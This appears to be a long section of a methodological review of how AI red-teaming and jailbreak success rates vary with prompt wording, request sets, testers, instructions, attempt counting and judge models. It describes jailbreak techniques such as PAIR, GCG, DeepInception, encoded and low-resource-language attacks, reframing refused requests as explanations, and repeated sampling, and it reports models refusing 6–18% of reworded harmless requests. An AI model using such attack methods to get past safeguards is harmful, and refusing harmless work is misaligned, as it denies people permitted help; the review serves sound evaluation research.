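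Rewording a request can affect refusals much more when it changes what is being asked for than when it only paraphrases. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests to explain the same topic, and the refusals disappeared in 263 cases. A tester who treated these rewrites as paraphrases would report a very large effect of wording, even though the attacker would be getting something different and often less useful.

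Wording also affects whether models refuse harmless requests. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 safe prompts in the same way, the models refused 6–18% of them in at least one new wording after answering the original. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found similar contradictions between paraphrases of harmless requests. The inconsistency was sometimes widespread and sometimes confined to particular kinds of content, a difference that an overall false-refusal rate can hide. They also found cases where a stricter model was no less consistent. Sensitivity to wording may therefore be a general feature of how these models decide what to refuse, leading them both to answer some harmful requests and to refuse some harmless ones.

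### Changes to the rest of the prompt

In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested how much the text that usually accompanies a harmful request matters, using 520 requests and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They included or left out three parts of the prompt: a system instruction to be cautious and harmless, a fixed instruction about the format of the answer, and one of four attacks. A judge model scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and scores of 3 or more counted as successes.

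Machado and colleagues compared pairs of configurations with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores from one tend to be higher than scores from the other. Under an attack that encodes the request, removing the cautious system instruction raised the success rate from 1.5% to 6.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 22% to 31% on Llama 2 7B. The difference was statistically significant for four of the six models with data, although for one of those four, removing the instruction slightly lowered the success rate.

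Removing the format instruction had a much larger effect. It cut the same attack's success rate from 96% to zero on one Zephyr model and from 85% to zero on a Mistral model, and the difference was significant for all seven models. On another Zephyr model, the attack did worse than no attack, with encoded requests succeeding 12% of the time and plain ones 20%.

There are two reasons for caution about the study's statistics. The Mann–Whitney test treats the two sets of scores as independent, although both came from the same 520 requests. Ignoring the pairing probably made the test miss some small differences, so it doesn't cast much doubt on the large ones. A more worrying problem is that two tables disagree about the model Vicuna 7B. Under what appears to be the same configuration, one reports a success rate of 57% and the other 91%. With 520 requests, chance can't plausibly explain a 34-point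 gap. The study is good evidence that the surrounding text can change success rates drastically, but its exact figures are less reliable.

Unlike paraphrasing, these changes somewhat alter the threat model, because the system instruction belongs to the deployment context and the other two parts belong to the attack. A reader needs to know the whole prompt before comparing two success rates.

Few earlier researchers had tested for such effects. Machado and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on language model safety and found relevant statistical analysis in four. They acknowledge that a stricter count would leave only two, or 5%. Even that may be too high, because those two papers report precision and recall, which describe how accurate a classifier is.

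### What the requests ask for

If some of a test's "harmful" requests are harmless, differences in results between requests will partly reflect mistakes in the list. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a 2024 study's set of 160 requests, ten for each of 16 uses that AI providers prohibit. When the requests were sent without any attack, their success rate ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content and the disclosure of AI use, it reached 80–94%.

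Some of the requests in those categories are ordinary questions, so such rates do not show that the models had hardly any safeguards there. One of the adult-content requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Neither answer would break the providers' rules on any reasonable reading. Pooling these with requests for help making a phishing website produces an average that combines how often a model answers ordinary questions with how often it helps with a crime.

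In the "political activities" category, only one of the ten requests clearly asks for a violation of OpenAI's policy. Most of the other nine ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign emails for different groups of voters, and a model can say yes without doing it. Llama 3 responded to some of them by asking for more details, and to others with generic templates. It refused the one clear violation, a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. A model that refused only that request and answered the other nine could score 90% in the category while behaving almost exactly as the policy requires.

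Ten requests are also too few to measure a category precisely. Even if they were a random sample of the category, eight successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

Larger sets still show big differences between categories. Larsen sorted the 876 requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, at 46%. Sorting by keyword is crude, but errors in sorting alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many requests concern copyright, which is probably not the harm most readers of a safety report have in mind.

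The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the effectiveness of safeguards on more capable models can vary hugely with the type of harmful request, the provider, and whether anyone can download the model. The report also compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal attack, one that works across many requests, on the second system as on the first. That comparison covers only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so it is weak evidence about protection against fraud or harassment. The finished attacks performed similarly on both systems, so a test that reported only their success rates would have missed the improvement.

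Developers often describe progress in general terms. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red teaming. That could be true on average even if Astra had become worse in one category. To rule this out, readers would need the success rate and the number of requests for each category.

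## How much do results depend on who tests and what they are told?

The studies of wording compared texts that researchers had fixed in advance. In many red-teaming exercises, however, testers make up their attacks as they go, so two people with the same assignment will send different requests, and one may give up long before the other. The resulting attack success rate (ASR) depends on the testers as well as the system.

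Whether differences between testers are a problem depends on the threat model. An estimate of what ordinary members of the public could get out of a system should include those differences, and a handful of testers is too few to measure them well. A crowd's average success rate, however large the crowd, is of little use for estimating what a determined specialist could do.

### A crowd in which 50 people did most of the work

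*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise that Anthropic ran between November 2021 and June 2022, on models that are now only of historical interest. In it, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, each a conversation in which the worker tried to "make the AI behave badly". Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two possible responses and chose the more harmful one. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation, and on average they counted about 35% of their attacks as successful.

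Roughly 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks, which is more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for the other 274. An average over all the attacks therefore mostly reflects these 50 workers. If they succeeded 45% of the time and the others 25%, the average attack would succeed 41% of the time, but the average worker would succeed only 28% of the time. The 28% is the better estimate of what a typical person could manage, and readers can't work it out from a report that gives only the 41%.

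Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they had a financial incentive to produce many attacks quickly. Some of them reused one sentence, asking for an insult about a different group each time. These nearly identical attacks increase the total but add little information.

To separate skill from volume, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a mixed model, a regression that estimates average effects and, alongside them, how much individual testers differ. They allowed for the system under attack, the harmfulness of the worker's stated plan and the platform the worker came from. They plot an estimate for each worker and conclude that some were particularly effective and others were not, but they give no figure for the spread. (The public dataset labels each conversation with an anonymous worker number, so anyone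 could calculate one.)

The measure of effectiveness poses a further difficulty. An attack was effective if it drew a response with a low "harmlessness score", and the model that assigned the scores was trained on the workers' own choices between pairs of responses. The most prolific workers probably supplied most of those choices. If they had an unusual idea of harm, the scores would tend to favour their attacks.

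The main comparisons, between models of different sizes and with different safety measures, held up when the analysis allowed for differences between workers. Random assignment probably helped, since workers could not choose which model to attack and the strong testers were spread across all of them. The success rates themselves could still depend on who was testing, because a more skilful crowd might have had more success against every model.

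Nobody can say which kinds of people did best, because Anthropic collected the attack data anonymously and the results can't be matched to the demographic survey that 115 of the workers completed. About two thirds of the workers had a college degree, twice the share in the US population, but the data can't show whether that affected their results.

The attacks the crowd missed are more informative. No worker asked for a malicious program, although the models had been trained on some computer code. A few of Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, broke one of the models by asking it to play a malevolent character, and also found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's nearly 39,000 attempts. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether the workers who asked for bomb-making instructions knew enough to tell a working answer from a useless one.

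### Testers from the groups at risk

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of testers' backgrounds. For this Google DeepMind study, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model in January 2024. In some conversations, the tester had to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race or gender, or a combination such as Black women. Members of the targeted group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the other half. The researchers expected members to know the common slurs and stereotypes better, and so to write attacks closer to those of real malicious users.

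Success did not differ significantly between the two groups of testers, but the comparison could have missed a real effect of background. Every tester received detailed instructions, including which rule to make the model break and how hard to push, which may have reduced differences that would appear if people worked from their own ideas.

Background mattered more clearly among the people who judged the conversations. Judges from the targeted group said that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper reports 30% in its text and 39% in a table. The same table shows outsiders flagging 41% of the hate-speech conversations and 41% of those about stereotypes, so their overall figure should also be 41%. The gap is between four and 15 points, depending on which numbers are right. Only the difference on hate speech (50% against 41%) was statistically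 significant on its own.

The two sets of judges also seemed to object to different things. Members of a group more often flagged indirect allusions and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often flagged a model for not challenging a user's offensive remark. An exercise with no judges from the group could therefore record a low rate partly because nobody recognised the harm.

Researchers who recruit by background may not find enough people from some groups. Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, and because they matched judges to the groups being attacked, they could test fewer attacks on those groups. With a small pool, a result for "Asian men" also depends on a few individuals, and researchers may mistake their personal skill or strictness for a trait of the group.

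Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked only with people targeted by the stereotype being tested. Their 20 participants had studied at universities outside Seoul, which many South Koreans look down on. This prejudice passes for a fair judgement of merit, so outsiders may not recognise it. Each participant received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours and spent part of it trying to get a language model to express the prejudice.

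Kim and colleagues report that participants turned their experience of discrimination into strategies for finding bias. But all 20 came from the stigmatised group, so the study can't show that they found more failures, or different ones, than outsiders would have. Participants also told the researchers beforehand which models they would test. If those choices differed, differences in success between participants could come from the models rather than the testers.

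The work caused participants stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although helping to protect others also gave them a greater sense of agency. The researchers had expected some strain and screened applicants for symptoms of trauma. They turned away seven people who reported signs such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness, and gave them information about counselling. This was surely right, but it may have excluded some of the people whom the prejudice had hurt most. Any exercise that recruits testers for their experience of harm faces the same trade-off between protecting people and including those most affected.

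### What testers look for

Some differences between exercises come from what testers are asked to do. Weidinger and colleagues took random samples of up to 4,000 conversations from their own exercise, Anthropic's, and a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and grouped them by theme. The table shows what share of each sample fell under some of the most common themes.

| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
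|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Creative and sexually explicit writing | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | Under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% |

A pooled ASR from any of these exercises would mostly reflect the themes its testers concentrated on. STAR told its testers which rule to break and often which group to target. Anthropic's instructions were much looser, but they suggested four example topics, including asking for help with something illegal. Requests for help with malicious acts became the largest theme in the Anthropic sample. The instructions didn't mention computer code, and no attacks on it appeared. The suggestions may have influenced what testers tried, although testers might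 have thought of crime without them.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of instructions, because the three exercises used different people and different models, and the grouping may partly reflect the style of the models' responses. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that leaving testers free produces broad coverage. Weidinger and colleagues found that conversations from the open-ended exercises also clustered, but around different themes. They concede that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise when detailed instructions specify the attack.

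STAR also drew its instructions at random from the possible combinations, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each element afterwards without collecting extra data. They found, for example, that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which separate results for race and for gender would not have revealed.

### An experiment on instructions

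Feffer and others surveyed red-teaming practice in 2024 and argued that it lacked structure. A follow-up, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways in which their instructions differ. Some instructions name no particular harm, while others define several categories. They range in length from a single line to more than 500 words. Time limits for human testers range from 30 minutes to two weeks.

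Human testers and attacking models also get opposite kinds of instructions. Exercises usually tell people what they must not do, such as delete data, but often tell attacking models that no law or ethical standard binds them, perhaps because the models would otherwise refuse the work. Two exercises can test the same system for the same kind of harm and give their testers almost entirely different instructions.

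For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers. The source of each set of instructions appears below, with the features that matter for the results.

| Source of the instructions | Words | Gives examples | Defines the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the 2022 crowd exercise) | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta (crowdworkers) | 138 | No | Yes |
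| KAIST (the study by Kim and colleagues) | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan (security professionals) | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute (a public competition) | 373 | Yes | Yes |

The language model GLM-4.7-Flash rewrote each of the five for three kinds of harm: to autonomy, to people's bodies or property, and to mental health. Each version described the harm at one of three levels of detail: the general kind, a narrower type, or that type with one specific example. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 instruction sets.

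The same model then acted as the tester. For each set, it wrote 100 attacks and refined them with PAIR, the attack method that Maple and colleagues also used. The targets were five models that anyone can download, three from the company Mistral and two from the GLM family. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored the responses from 1 to 10, and the ASR in this study is the share of attacks that scored 6 or more.

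| Feature of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| General harm / narrower type / specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

All four features were statistically significant in a mixed model that also accounted for the target, the kind of harm and the source of the instructions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacking model a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. They think medium-length instructions may do worst because they restrict the attacker without giving it enough useful information. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

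The effect of more detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail lowered the ASR for harm to autonomy from 19.2% with the general description to 15.3% with a specific example, and for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, the ASR fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the ASR for physical harm was 13.9% with the general description and about 5% at both more detailed levels, so a tester could report either rate for the same model depending on the level of detail.

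Before choosing between such rates, it helps to ask whom the instructions are for. Malicious users never see the briefing that a red team receives. If adding an example to the briefing raises the ASR from 14% to 22%, the system hasn't become more dangerous, and the testers working without an example were simply worse stand-ins for the attacker. For a claim about capable attackers, the more productive instructions are therefore the more informative ones. Averaging over good and bad instructions would understate the risk. (As with the best of several jailbreaks, the organisers should confirm the best instructions on fresh attacks.)

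### How far the results can be trusted

The researchers assigned the level of detail, but changing it also changed the attacker's request. For example, "autonomy harm" became copyright infringement and then a request for a long passage from a particular novel, while "physical harm" became loss of life and then a request for instructions for making a particular poison. The effect of detail is therefore mixed with differences between requests, which can be large. The most detailed level had only one example for each kind of harm, so the rise for psychological harm may be due to the particular request used.

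Feffer and colleagues recorded the instructions' length, examples and definitions after the instructions had been written, rather than assigning them, and they describe this evidence as observational. Only two of the five sources give examples, and those two differ from the other three in many other ways. Even if they had the two highest success rates, that would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two sources out of five. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 depends on an estimate of how much sources differ for other reasons, and that estimate has to come from the same five sources. Solving this would take more sources, or versions of the same instructions with and without examples, rather than more attacks.

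Another weakness of the finding about length is that it doesn't settle whether short or long instructions work better. Long instructions had the highest raw ASR, but short ones did better than long ones once the analysis adjusted for the other features. Medium-length instructions came last in both comparisons.

The analysis also treats the attacks from one instruction set as more independent than they are, because it adjusts for the source and the kind of harm but has no separate term for the 45 sets. If the sets differ by about four percentage points for reasons the analysis leaves out, the intra-cluster correlation (how alike results within one group are, from 0 to 1) is about 0.01. With about 460 results per set, even this small correlation would make the variance of a comparison between sets more than five times what the analysis assumes. After a rough correction, the effect of length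 would still be significant, but the effect of detail would not.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions accounts for nearly as much variation as the choice of target model. The next table lists the variance components behind that conclusion on the log-odds scale, the usual scale for modelling yes-or-no outcomes. The last column shows what a 17% ASR would become if the source of variation in that row raised it by one standard deviation.

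| Source of variation | Number of groups | Variance | Share of total | A 17% ASR becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four instruction features | – | 0.228 | 6% | 25% |
| Target model | 5 | 0.074 | 2% | 21% |
| Kind of harm | 3 | 0.046 | 1% | 20% |
| Source of the instructions | 5 | 0.021 | Under 1% | 19% |
| Individual attacks and chance | – | 3.29 | 90% | – |

These figures make the claim look too modest, because the four instruction features account for about three times as much variation as the target model. But the 0.228 includes the three features that the researchers didn't assign. The row for the source of the instructions is also small partly because examples and definitions, which vary only between sources, already account for some of the differences between sources. And telling testers to look for another kind of harm changes the question, so it is odd to count that as an effect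 of how one asks it.

Estimates of variance from so few groups are also very imprecise. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to nearly 2 for the kind of harm, which has three groups, and from about 0.03 to 0.6 for the target model, which has five. These intervals overlap too much to show which factor matters more.

The claim that instructions matter nearly as much as the target holds for the original five models, but not when a sixth is included. In an appendix, Feffer and colleagues add a proprietary frontier model, whose name they withhold for now, and the variance between targets rises from 0.074 to 3.035. If the other components stayed about the same, the target would account for nearly half of all the variation, and the instructions for very little. The choice of target had looked unimportant because the original five models gave way about equally easily.

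The directions of the effects were more consistent than their relative sizes. All four features remained significant with six targets, although definitions only just did (p = 0.050). Using a frontier model as the attacker also reproduced the main patterns, with higher success rates overall. On the frontier target alone, however, length had no significant effect (p = 0.328). Detail (p = 0.047) and examples (p = 0.049) were barely significant, and only definitions (p = 0.006) would remain significant after correcting for testing four features at once. Attacks on the frontier target succeeded less often, so the test had less chance of detecting any effect. But length was the strongest predictor in the main analysis, and the lack of a significant effect on the most heavily defended model is a good reason not to generalise from that finding.

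### Attackers that imitate people

The five sets of instructions were written for people, but only language models followed them in the experiment. Feffer and colleagues accept that simulations cannot replace research with human participants. A security professional who reads a vague briefing can ask what the organisers want, or ignore parts of it and rely on experience. GLM-4.7-Flash received the text with an added instruction to return a list of 20 prompts, and those prompts didn't work until PAIR had refined them.

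The attacking model also has safety training. It refused to write attacks when its reasoning mode was on, so the researchers switched that mode off. If a definition of harm made the model write milder attacks, the ASR would be lower because of the attacker's safety training, and a human tester might not respond to the definition in the same way. This would explain the effect of definitions at least as well as refusals by the target would. Comparing the attacks before sending them to any target could help distinguish the two explanations.

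The same caution applies to giving an attacking model a persona, such as a security expert or a member of a minority group. Feffer and colleagues note that instructions for attacking models often assign the role of an expert without saying much about what an expert knows. Instructions for people are more likely to state a real requirement, such as professional experience or a specialised degree. A persona is just more text in the instructions, so if changing it changes the ASR, this shows that the attacking model responds to the description. Changing the persona may also turn up failures that the default attacker missed.

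Attacks written by a model playing a persona don't show that real people who fit the description would attack in the same way or succeed as often. A model asked to play a graduate of a regional Korean university will draw on what others have written about such graduates, which may well include the stereotype under test. Ten personas also can't count as ten testers, because one model writes all the attacks, with the same tendencies and gaps each time.

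Simulated testers could still replace human testers if they had first reproduced the differences among human testers. One way to check is to compare the simulation with STAR, where human testers succeeded about equally often, as far as the study could tell, whether or not they belonged to the group their attacks targeted. If a simulation of the same task produced a large gap between members and outsiders, the most likely cause would be the attacking model's assumptions about those groups.

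## How much do results depend on how success is counted?

Two teams could run the same attacks on the same system and still report very different attack success rates (ASRs), because the rate also depends on how many attempts each request gets, how many of them must succeed, and who or what judges the responses.

### One attempt against 392

In 2023, Huang and others compared their own attack, generation exploitation, with an existing one called GCG on Meta's Llama 2 13B. They reported that generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two attacks had been given different numbers of responses. Generation exploitation drew 392 per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. GCG got a single response per request. The 89% is therefore close to an at-least-once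 rate with K = 392, while the 31% is a one-shot rate.

Even a weak attack looks strong with 392 attempts, because a request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. So the gap doesn't show whether generation exploitation or GCG is more effective. GCG would probably have scored above 31% with more attempts, but it also runs 500 rounds of computation to refine its text before that one response is generated, so counting responses understates how much computation it uses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG would succeed on a request if any of 392 versions of its text from those rounds worked.

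Repeating a plain request can succeed almost as often as using a sophisticated attack. The 2024 study whose 160 requests included many harmless questions compared 17 attacks. It tried each attack about 50 times per request, but tried each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of the plain requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each plain request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. The 2024 study's best attack on this model reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

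The five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little because the two figures come from different judges. The harmless questions also raise both figures, and a temperature of 2.0 is far higher than most services use, so the 83% is weak evidence that Llama 2 was dangerous. It is still a good reason for anyone who reports a new attack's success within K tries to also report the success rate of K plain repetitions.

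Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. No request succeeded when only one response was counted, but with 100 responses, half succeeded at least once according to a model judge, and about 42% did by an author's informal reading of the responses.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B, another model from 2023, reversed when both had the same limit on responses. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response per request, and an attack based on rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. With at most five responses each, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The limit may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five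 separate searches to one, giving it fewer starting points. They report no significance tests. The gaps of 32 and 50 points are too large to attribute to the choice of requests, but nobody repeated the searches to measure how much the figures vary from run to run.

### Requiring success every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, object that a jailbreak that works once in ten tries gets the same credit as one that works every time. They propose counting a request as a success only if all k evaluations of it come out as harmful. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

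p × p × … × p = pᵏ.

A request with an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only an 11% chance of succeeding all ten times. With more attempts across a set of requests, the at-least-once rate rises towards the share of requests that can succeed at all, and the every-attempt rate falls towards the share that always succeed. After two attempts, the every-attempt rate would be 0.04% for model A above, whose risk is spread evenly over all requests, and still 2% for model B, whose risk is concentrated in a few.

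Someone who wants one set of instructions can ignore nine refusals if the tenth attempt works. A developer who counted a jailbreak as successful only when it worked on every attempt would make a vulnerable system look secure against that person. This stricter rule makes more sense for assessing the threat from an attacker who builds an automated service on a jailbreak and needs it to work each time, or for checking whether a published jailbreak is reproducible.

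Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, Monteuuis and colleagues found that the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. The rate for the attack PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared in every combination when they switched off the judge's randomness. If the attacked model had generated a new response for each verdict, the verdicts would have varied even with a perfectly consistent judge. The experiment therefore seems to have measured how often a judge gives different verdicts on the same response, not how reliable the attacks are.

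The sizes of these effects are less reliable than the explanation for them. Monteuuis and colleagues give their sample as 1,000 requests in one place and ten in another. They also say in their introduction that a more random judge inflates the attack success rate, but in their results a more random judge cuts one attack's rate from 86% to 32% when success requires ten harmful verdicts.

The counting rule also determines which of a judge's mistakes matter. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its mistakes are independent and one harmful verdict in 50 attempts counts as a success, about 39.5% of requests will be counted as successful attacks even if every response was harmless. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row nearly eliminates that error, but a judge that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time will flag ten harmful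 responses in a row only 35% of the time.

### Three judges and eight attacks

Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment used eight attacks, three small models and 50 requests, with three ways of judging success. The crudest was keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third was the model Qwen3-30B, which followed a published set of criteria. It recorded whether the response was a refusal (r = 1 if so, 0 if not) and rated how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it was, each from 1 to 5. The published formula is

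score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. A response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and just fails. (Nguyen and colleagues say that they still need to verify that their own code rescales the ratings in this way.)

The table gives the share of the 150 combinations of request and model on which four of the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
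|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |

Attacks that used low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from, ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last when Qwen3-30B judged the responses. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, although the attacker has learned nothing from them.

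The three judges have no consistent order from lenient to strict. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B counted 56. On Vicuna, Qwen3-30B counted persuasive prompts as successful for all 50 requests, four more than keyword matching did. Qwen3-30B had also written the persuasive prompts, which is a reason to be cautious about that perfect score.

A gap of 93 points is large enough to believe without a significance test. The study's more serious omission is the lack of reference labels, meaning verdicts from people whom the researchers would treat as correct. Without them, a disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be applying their own definition of success correctly. The translated requests suggest that keyword matching is unreliable for one attack, but there is no comparable evidence to settle whether DeepInception's true rate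 is nearer to zero or to 37%.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

Reference labels let testers calculate two rates for a judge. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags as harmful. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful.

Suppose a single attempt really succeeds with probability α. The judge then sees a harmful response with probability α and flags it with probability TPR. It sees a harmless one with probability 1 − α and flags it with probability FPR. Adding the two gives

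expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can look different. In their example, both systems fail half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
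| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

For System C, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For System D, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System D looks 14 percentage points worse only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Readers could not detect this from the judge's accuracy, which is 80% on both systems.

False positives matter more as systems get safer. If both systems actually failed 2% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the expected attack success rates would be about 17% and 31%, and more than nine in ten of the counted successes would be false positives. For a well-defended system, the judge's false positive rate may be the most important number missing from a report.

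Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This correction returns 50% for both systems, which is the right answer. It requires a sample of human-labelled responses for each system, and for each attack if the judge's errors vary between attacks. When the TPR and FPR are close together, small errors in estimating them produce large errors in α. When they are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information and no correction is possible.

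Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error on other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### Checking judges against people

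*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 human labels on responses from four models that anyone can download, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four widely used judge models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance on average. One judge correctly classified 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. In one case, correcting for false positives moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, from the highest attack success rate to the lowest.

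The coin-flip result describes accuracy only on responses that another judge model had already flagged as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues showed people only these responses to save labelling effort. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of a typical test. A judge could do badly on the flagged responses and still be right about most responses overall, but the flagged responses determine the ASR.

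The published figures conflict on how often the first judge was wrong. Schwinn and colleagues count 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, which makes 22% harmful, but they print 78% beside the smaller number. They say that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, so 22% is probably right. If so, nearly four in five of the flagged responses were false alarms. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before counting that request as a success, which helps as long as the judge doesn't make the same mistake on all of them.

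Many companies encounter these problems when they use vulnerability scanners, which send a stock of attacks to a system and report the attack success rate for each type. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested a popular scanner called Garak on three models. They had the same set of about 23,000 responses scored by Garak's built-in judges, most of which follow simple rules, and by the model Grok 4.1. Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

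Disagreement on individual responses can overstate the effect on the ASR. If each judge flags 10 responses out of 100 that the other passes, they disagree on 20% but report the same rate. Such cancelling can't make the results reliable in a category like "misleading", where the judges disagreed on 97% of responses. Measured against the study's reference, Garak's own judge was right 2% of the time in that category. Guessing would do far better, so the judge's rule and the reference were probably based on opposite definitions of success.

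The reference was itself a model, GPT-5.2. Across the 22 unstable categories, Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is reassuring but rests on one person's view. Garak's built-in judge did better than Grok 4.1 in four of the 22 categories, so replacing every rule with a model would have made some of the scanner's results worse.

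### When human raters disagree

Treating human labels as correct assumes that people agree on what is harmful. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *DICES Dataset*, using 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 American raters, balanced by age and ethnicity, and removed 19 for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each rated every conversation, whereas most studies use three to five raters per item.

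A safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while in 4% the reverse happened. The reported rate of unsafe conversations would therefore be 26 percentage points higher using the expert's labels than using the crowd's.

Some of the disagreement may come from the design of the rating form. Raters answered 16 detailed questions, and a single "yes" was enough to count a conversation as unsafe. A rater who answered "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions would rate 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. Overall, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues say they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

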